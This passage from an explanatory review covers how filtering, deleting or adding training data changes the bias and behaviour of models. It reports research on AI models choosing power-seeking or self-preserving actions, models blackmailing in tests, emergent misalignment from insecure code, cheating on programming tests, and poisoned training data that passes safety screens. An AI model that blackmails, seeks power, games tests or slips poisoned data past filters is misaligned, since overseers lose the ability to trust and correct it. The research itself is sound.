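south: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

The model then predicts an average of 63.6% for group A and 56.4% for group B, so about 7 points of the original 20-point gap remain. If the model had three independent clues as good as the address, it could predict the group correctly 90% of the time, and about 13 points would remain. Deleting the address too would stop the model from using it to infer the group, but an address may also contain information that the lender has good reason to use.

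Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, acknowledged a similar risk. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Sometimes several sets of swaps would save the same number of people, so the algorithm needs a way to break the tie. The researchers asked 289 people to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and past skin cancer, and used the answers to set the algorithm's priorities. They left out race because most people in an earlier survey did not consider it an acceptable basis for the choice.

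In simulations, the algorithm matched 30-year-olds who rarely drank and had no other illness nearly twice as often as 70-year-olds who drank heavily and had had cancer. Without the priorities, it matched every kind of patient about 62% of the time. The researchers write that including race might have taught the algorithm to use it, but that omitting it "leaves open the possibility of more subtle and hidden forms of bias". If heavy drinking were more common among patients of one race, for example, those patients would get fewer kidneys even though the algorithm had no record of race. The study did not test for this, and doing so would require data on the patients' race.

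Another approach keeps the proxies but adjusts their values. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, applied it to 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. One of their two methods replaces a Black applicant's value with the value at the same rank among white applicants. For example, a debt ratio higher than that of 30% of Black applicants becomes the ratio higher than that of 30% of white applicants. The method adjusts every feature that race is assumed to influence, as well as the recorded loan decisions.

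The gap in predicted approvals fell from 19 percentage points to about one. A standard measure of how well the model ranks applicants was 0.716 before and 0.713 after, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured the second against adjusted decisions. The method assumes that every effect of race on these features and decisions is unfair, and that the researchers have correctly identified which features race influences. It also needs a record of each applicant's race, so a lender that had deleted that data couldn't use the method.

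### Deleting the examples that harm the worst group

A curator can also leave every feature in place and delete the examples that teach the model to rely on the wrong one. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, look for these examples by estimating the effect of each one. They train 100 models, each on half of the data, and use them to estimate how much a training example i raises or lowers a model's confidence in the right answer for each group g. If that effect is τᵢ(g) and the current loss on the group is ℓ(g), the example's score is

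Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ(g)) × τᵢ(g) / Σ exp(ℓ(g))

Groups with a high loss therefore count for more. Suppose a model that sorts people into "young" and "old" has a loss of 1.5 on old women and 0.5 on old men, which gives the two groups weights of 73% and 27%. A photograph that lowers confidence by 0.02 for the women and raises it by 0.03 for the men scores

0.73 × (−0.02) + 0.27 × 0.03 ≈ −0.007

D3M deletes every example with a negative score, so this photograph goes. With equal weights it would have scored +0.005 and stayed.

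The table gives worst-group accuracy for D3M and for two simple ways of balancing the groups. One deletes examples at random until all groups are the same size. The other keeps the dataset the same size and draws equally from each group during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced by deletion | Balanced by sampling | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits, young or old | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
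| Celebrity portraits, blond or not | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

D3M did at least as well as balancing on all four, and better than the group-robust training described earlier on two. It also deletes less data than balancing does. The young-or-old data contain 40,000 portraits from the common groups (young women and old men) and 10,000 from the rare ones, so balancing by deletion removes 30,000. D3M removed between 10,000 and 12,500 (the paper's figures don't quite agree).

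Many of the portraits with the lowest scores had wrong labels. They were concentrated in categories such as young people with grey hair, and some of the "grey" hair was really platinum blond. When Jain and colleagues deleted every portrait in the five worst categories, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. But a young person with grey hair may also be a real, rare case, and the retrained model had no such examples to learn from. The test grouped people by age and gender, so the result doesn't show how the model performed on young people who really had grey hair.

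D3M needs group labels for the validation data, though not for the much larger training set. A variant, Auto-D3M, instead splits the validation examples into two groups according to which training examples influence them most. Its accuracy on the worst group of each dataset was between 75% and 84%. It wasn't fully automatic on MultiNLI, where the researchers already knew which feature to look for and picked the split that separated sentences with negation from those without.

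### Deleting the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a very small part of the data can cause a network to learn a shortcut. They drew a line across 100 small training photographs, which made up 2% of one class and 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line across test photographs from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training. The network made this mistake on almost all of them when the line had been on the 100 hardest training photographs, but on hardly any when it had been on the 100 easiest.

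A likely reason is that easy photographs give the network enough information without the line. The network used the line on easy photographs early in training but later stopped. On hard photographs, the line remained the simplest way to get the right answer.

Deleting the hardest examples should therefore weaken the shortcut, even if nobody knows what it is. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on celebrity portraits sorted by gender, in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Excluding the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but excluding even the easiest 97% did not. Excluding a small share of the hardest portraits in each class, with or without glasses, also worked. The same method worked on photographs in which a network had mistaken dog sleds for skis, probably because both appear with snow.

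This works only if the confounding feature is fairly weak. When the feature is strong, like the background in Waterbirds, the network can easily classify even a hard-to-recognise bird if the background matches the label. The hardest pictures are then mostly those where the background doesn't match, and deleting them would make the network rely more on the background. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to delete the hardest examples only from groups in which the feature agreed with the label.

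| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Hardest examples deleted, using group labels | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

With the gain on Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by more than five points. Ordinary training also did far better on the worst group here than in Jain and colleagues' tests (74.8% against 57.9%), so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

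In NC State's press release, *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says the technique works "even when you have no idea" which correlations the model relies on. That is true of the weak features, but a developer who doesn't know what the feature is can't easily tell whether it is weak. The release gives the example of a dog detector that learns to rely on collars because many of the dogs wear them. If nearly all of them do, deleting the hardest photographs would mostly remove those of dogs without collars.

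Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to avoid this problem by measuring two kinds of difficulty. They first train a network that is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each pass through the data, they give each example the weight

w = exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05, so training increasingly favours examples that are already easy for the network. This network is then frozen, and a second is trained to supply what it lacks. The two networks' losses separately measure the difficulty of the background and of the bird. A network trained on 10% of Waterbirds, chosen using these scores, did about 11% better on the worst group than one trained on all the data.

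The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that the confounding feature is easier to learn than the real one. If birds were easier to recognise than backgrounds, the two scores would swap meanings.

### How much does balancing achieve?

Balancing the groups by deleting examples is crude, but it worked well on Waterbirds. The smallest of the four groups has 56 pictures, so equal groups leave only 224 of the 4,795. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.9% to 85.5%. Jain and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, which probably explains why so few pictures were enough. On MultiNLI, the same method hardly helped the worst group, and average accuracy across groups fell from 80.9% to 73.6%.

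Fazla and Hashemi's theory helps to explain why balancing works when it does. In their simplified network, a confounding feature dominates early training if

strength of the confounding feature × (2α − 1) > strength of the real feature

where α is the share of examples in which the confounding feature agrees with the label. At α = 95%, the multiplier is 0.9, so the confounding feature needs to be only slightly stronger than the real one. At 55% it has to be ten times as strong. At 50%, when the data are balanced, the multiplier is zero and the condition can't hold.

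Even so, balance doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the feature. Khani and Liang give an example with four real features and two training cases:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training case A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training case B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The feature s has the same value in both cases, so it can't predict y at all. But the model with the smallest squared weights still uses it:

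prediction = ⅔z₁ − ⅓z₂ + ⅓s

This fits both cases. A weight of ⅓ on s lets the model put less weight on z₁, and a small negative weight on z₂ cancels the effect of s in case B. For a new case with z₂ = 2, z₃ = 1, s = 1 and a true answer of 1, the model predicts −⅓, while a model without s predicts 0, which is closer. Khani and Liang prove that for any such balanced data with at least four features and fewer examples than features, there are real features for which hiding s helps and others for which it does harm. We therefore can't decide whether to hide s just from how often s and y occur together.

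There is also evidence from real data. Researchers proposed adding comments to the training data until each identity term, such as "gay", appeared equally often in toxic and harmless comments. This reduced the bias, but later work found that a model trained on balanced data can still be sensitive to the balanced feature. One reason could be that balancing the word "gay" doesn't balance related words, such as the names of bars or festivals, which may still occur mostly in one kind of comment.

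### The coin at the end of the level

Deleting examples can break the correlation between a confounding feature and the right answer only if the two disagree in some of the data. If they never disagree, the correlation remains no matter which examples a curator deletes.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this case in CoinRun, a simple video game where the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards instead of labels, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but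 pursues the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, mostly by bumping into it on the way. A program that only moved right got the coin in 55.5%.

Deleting training levels wouldn't have helped, because "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward in all of them. Langosco and colleagues instead added counterexamples by training further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to reduce the failure greatly, and larger shares reduced it further.

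Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough, even though an agent that always runs to the end still gets more than half of those coins by accident and so loses only about 1% of its total reward. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the pictures show a bird on a mismatched background, yet ordinary training still does badly on the worst group. The number and variety of the counterexamples may explain the difference. In CoinRun, 2% of the 100,000 computer-generated levels that Armstrong and colleagues used would be 2,000 different levels, which are hard to memorise, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land.

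The location of the counterexamples also seems to matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using the location until the region was quite large, since going to the corner still works well when the cheese is nearby. A few counterexamples far from the corner may therefore teach an agent more than many close to it, although nobody compared the two within the same game.

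### Adding examples instead of removing them

The CoinRun result supports broadening the training set instead of excluding examples. Adding counterexamples weakens a correlation while keeping the examples of ordinary cases, such as the stroller scenes in the thought experiment.

Broadening the training data can mean varying things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the weather, the background or a pedestrian's clothes. It can also mean adding cases where the right answer isn't obvious, such as a person sitting on the kerb with their feet in the road. Somebody has to decide what the car should do in such cases, and leaving them out only postpones the decision until the car encounters one.

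Adding examples also has limits. Feature combinations multiply too quickly for anyone to cover them all, since ten features with two values each already have 1,024. The added examples have to be realistic too. If every pedestrian in an unusual position comes from a simulator, a model may learn to brake for simulated people and keep its old shortcut for real ones, much as a large language model learns to treat scrambled pages differently from normal text.

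The hardest part is knowing which correlation to break. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, and someone who had not considered which one it would follow would not have known to add red lines to the training mazes.

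Software can help identify what to ask a human. Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly for a company that sells this kind of technology, let an agent explore 50 new levels without reward. Their algorithm then proposed two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, and a human picked the right one from two pictures. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both goals equally without asking anyone.

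The algorithm could offer the right goal because the new levels had coins in other places. For a car, no method can use the example of a wheelchair user travelling backwards until somebody thinks of it or happens to film one.

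## How does filtering training text change the behaviour of language models?

The text used to train language models includes almost every kind of writing, including abuse, dangerous instructions and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Developers can filter out such text so that a model doesn't learn to imitate it. This works well for hazardous facts but much less well for tendencies such as abusiveness or deceit, and deleting examples of these tendencies can make them harder to correct later.

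Developers can filter text at two stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each of billions of tokens from those before it. In fine-tuning, it trains on a far smaller set of examples, typically of an assistant answering users.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous topics in biology. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a word list, and a small classifier then decides which of those to delete. About 92% of documents were not flagged and skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

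On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four answers. To better measure what the models still knew, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated tests showed no clear loss. The researchers acknowledge that deleting so much text may have had effects that standard tests don't detect.

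Filtering also suppressed hazardous knowledge for longer under further training than methods applied after pretraining. The main rival method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with no biology in it, quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models were unaffected by the Wikipedia text and substantially resisted deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the rival methods withstood. Still, that is not a large amount for a determined attacker, and the researchers expect finding enough good hazardous text to be harder than paying for the computing.

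Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well on these, so a search tool could restore much of the information that the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

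Filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts for the same reason that it harms rare groups. Such facts appear in few documents, and a model can't reconstruct them from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is less effective against tendencies, because a model needs no special knowledge to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up such behaviour from text that no filter would remove.

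### Removing or adding text about AIs

Filtering might change how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI. Much writing about AI describes systems that lie, seek power or resist being switched off, and a model trained on it may predict that an AI assistant would do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they deleted text about AI and about sinister non-human minds, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

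The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a bad one that would help an AI gain power or survive. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
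| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 and 34 points, with about a ninth as much text. Doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. Adding examples probably worked better than removing text because the added documents often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had hardly seen an AI face such a choice. The near misses in the driving data help in a similar way, because they show the car getting through danger.

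A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 45% rate is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model behave badly. For each covered question, the researchers added about 2,800 documents about an AI choosing well in a similar situation, which comes close to teaching the answers. The uncovered questions are a better test, but the same AI system wrote all the questions in the same format. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well on a long task.

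The difference persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when in training they were added. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of that drop may be chance.

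Anthropic has used a similar remedy on its own models, some of which had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company attributes the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". It wrote stories in which fictional AIs in similar situations refuse to misbehave and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. However, because the stories resemble the test, this result is weak evidence of how the models would behave in other kinds of situations.

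### What toxicity filters cost

Developers were filtering abusive text out of training data before they worried about stories about AIs. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of filtering by pretraining 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently curated text. To filter for toxicity, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with a classifier and deleted those above a cutoff. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering and measured the results.

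| Cutoff | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavy filtering of toxic documents reduced the toxic text that the models wrote, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that recognised it best were trained with the reverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. This is a reason to keep toxic text in the training data for a model that will moderate a forum.

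Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less text, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a quality filter kept only 46% of the text and still improved the average by 0.7%. The kind of text the toxicity filter removes also matters. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, books were among the best-written sources but also scored as the most toxic, presumably because novels contain violence, sex and swearing. Leaving books out reduced toxic output by about 6% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

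### Why some toxic text can make correction easier

If a model trained on clean text is bad at recognising abuse, it may also be bad at avoiding it when asked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about a billion parameters. They gave every model the same amount of clean web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the total.

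They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, in which researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Another was preference training, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows the loss on ordinary text, and a rise means the correction has made the model worse at predicting that text.

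| Correction | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of these corrections it was less toxic. The toxicity of 2.6 in the bottom row came with a higher loss. At a loss of 2.60, the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones (e^2.60), and at 3.23 the number is 25. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, since the weakly steered 4chan model had lower toxicity and lower loss than the strongly steered clean model. When 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training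 data, the steered models became more toxic again.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores what it has learned. A model has to represent more features than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They call the largest overlap of feature i with any other feature its entanglement:

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

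where vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1. Pushing the activity a distance d along vᵢ also shifts feature j by

d × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Suppose a model's direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.9 with its direction for informal speech. A push of 5 against toxicity then also reduces informality by 4.5, and the model starts to write stiffly or badly. If the overlap is 0.3, informality falls by only 1.5. A model that represents toxicity separately and clearly can therefore suppress it without damaging much else.

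In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable: at least one pair of features must overlap by

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Features that were scarce in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples of them. The evidence from the larger models is weaker, because simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were only about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity, on average, in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them. The explanation could still be right, since a few parts of the network improved more than that and steering uses the best-performing parts. It would also fit Tice and colleagues' odd result that extra stories of bad AIs led to better behaviour after fine-tuning.

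The benefit lasts only while the steering is on. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can switch the steering off, which leaves a more toxic model than the one trained on clean text. If hazardous knowledge has been filtered out of the training text, however, an attacker has nothing to switch back on. A developer who publishes a model's parameters therefore has more reason to filter than one who keeps control of the model.

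### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training text can also cause unwanted behaviour that it does not resemble. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected it, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who have since produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

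A filter for hatred or bad medical advice would miss all of that code, while a filter for insecure code would catch it but might delete harmless examples too. When Betley's team kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code to use in teaching, models trained on these examples behaved normally in the standard tests. The danger seems to come from what an example implies about the assistant, which depends on the request as well as the answer.

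Bad behaviour learned from training data spreads more to some prompts than to others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a prompt provokes more bad behaviour the closer it lies to the training examples in the original model's internal representation (the average correlation with distance was −0.73). Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers from 12 combinations of topic and task. The kind of task affected the spread more than the topic did, so a model that has learned to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Measured rates of bad behaviour depend on the dataset, the model and the training set-up, so there is no standard rate (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

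No filter catches everything, so it matters how some bad examples among many good ones affect a model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Insecure code in the mixture | Bad answers, plain question | Bad answers, Python format |
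|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% would have barely changed how the model answers in a coding format, and plain questions would not have revealed the problem at either level. The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model on recipes of which 20%, all for fish, contained poison. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing good data with the bad, and left only about 0.4% bad answers in the Python format.

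Better filters may still help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a model to forecast what a dataset would teach and then deleted examples accordingly. The study measures harm as the rise in bad behaviour that fine-tuning causes:

induced misalignment = max(0, rate after fine-tuning − rate before)

averaged over several kinds of failure. On a real collection of conversations, forecast-based filtering added the least misalignment in all four models tested, although an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. The comparison also included deleting half the data at random, to check that the gain did not come merely from training on less.

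Filtering is harder when someone is trying to evade the filter. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, so diluting bad data with good data does not reliably weaken its effect.

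### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data in which a careful reader would find no sign of it, unlike the bad examples behind emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything but three-digit numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

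A preference for cats is harmless, but in the original work students also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers. No content filter could have prevented this, because the lists contain nothing objectionable. The signal is in which numbers the teacher produces. Later work traced the effect to a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens, and it vanished when the student did not train on those positions.

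How much this matters in practice is in dispute. Most experiments on openly available models use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of parameters W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Here α is a fixed scale, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have only 64,000 in total. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and measured how often a student mentioned wolves when its teacher favoured them. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. The student did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. They suggest that at some ranks the correction can match the teacher's numbers only by also reproducing the teacher's preference.

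The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The 50.4% rate came from tests that opened with the same standing instruction as the training examples. With no instruction, the rate at that rank was 12.9%. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but not a negligible one, because the rate reached 97.9% with another matching instruction.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads from teacher to student even when the student never sees the teacher's writing. The student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. This student became more misaligned than one trained on the teacher's text. These experiments also used LoRA, so they don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. They still mean that developers should check which model produced or scored the data, as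 well as what the data contain.

### Marking bad examples instead of removing them

A developer can also keep the bad text and tell the model that it is bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call one version of this conditional training. A separate model scores each piece of text for how well it fits human preferences, and the language model learns to predict the text given its score. Ordinary pretraining raises P(text), whereas conditional training raises

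P(text | score)

In conditional training, the training text is labelled as good or bad according to its score, and the developer asks for text with the good label when the model is in use. The model can still learn facts and grammar from the bad text, but it learns to produce such text only under the bad label. Conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and kept performance on ordinary tasks. It also did better than pretraining on all the text without labels and correcting the model afterwards. A later account, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares five such methods and finds conditional training the best overall, although filtering gave better results on a programming test.

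Labels don't always work so well. Li and colleagues' comparison included an older method that adds a sentence before each document saying whether the document is toxic. This lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another, which used half-finished sentences that could easily end in abuse.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary instructions. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar result, in which a model trained on examples of cheating on programming tests did not learn to cheat when the training prompts asked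 for it. As with the harmless teaching examples, this is probably because the model can produce the behaviour by following the request, so training changes its default behaviour less.

In effect, the developer deliberately creates a confounding feature. The instruction accompanies bad behaviour throughout the training data, and the developer hopes the model will rely on it. But nobody controls exactly what the model takes the feature to be. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Hitler when a question has a certain format. They trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one. Without an instruction, the other nine seldom or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When given the training instruction again, the nine did so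 almost every time. They also did so fairly often when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words.

A model picks up less of the unwanted behaviour when it trains on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, a model trained on its own output gave bad answers 11.6% of the time when the training instruction was repeated, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's output. Under similar or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own output gave no bad answers.

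One way to stop ordinary phrases from setting off the behaviour is to use a marker that doesn't resemble them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token. A new token has no meaning to a model, so they first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about the token. The documents described AIs as misbehaving in the context the token names and behaving well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the instructions, and tested it without the token.

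| | Without the documents or a special token | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice | 49% | 21% |
| Other bad behaviour | 41% | 17% |

The model also kept the harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German. Deleting the examples would have removed these habits too. But the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and instructions similar to those used in training still brought out bad behaviour when the token was absent. Plain inoculation prompting, which needs no new token or extra documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the rest.

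Training a model on documents about good behaviour doesn't seem to protect it from bad examples that come later. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same failure for machine-written documents when the bad examples involve cheating to earn a reward.

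## How can one check whether a removal has introduced bias?

The most direct check is to train one model with the removed examples and one without, then compare them on every group that matters. But the comparison can mislead if the developers picked the removal rule for its results, if the test data went through the same filter, or if the test includes too few people from a group. A sound check therefore has five steps:

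1. Write down the exclusion rule before seeing any results.
2. Compare the share of each group that the rule removes.
3. Inspect a random sample of what it removed.
4. Train models with and without the removal, several times each.
5. Test both by group on data that never passed through the filter.

### Fixing the rule in advance

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked at how about 30 articles treated outlying reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others those faster than 300. The cutoff for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers set cutoffs by percentages or standard deviations instead. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can try several, report the one that gives a significant result, and sincerely believe it was the right choice.

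To show how such freedom can produce false results, they ran a real experiment and reached the impossible conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. At the usual threshold, 5% of studies of a non-existent effect should give a false positive. In simulations, four kinds of flexible choice together raised this to 61%. Excluding outliers was not one of the four, so the 61% doesn't measure its effect. Vankov (2023) argues that arbitrary choices of outlier treatment also raise the false-positive rate considerably.

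Published articles don't show how often removing outliers introduces bias. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, found that sample sizes didn't match the reported statistics in 41% of articles that mentioned no exclusions, which suggests that many authors don't report exclusions or missing data. But the evidence in articles that did report removing outliers was no weaker than in the others.

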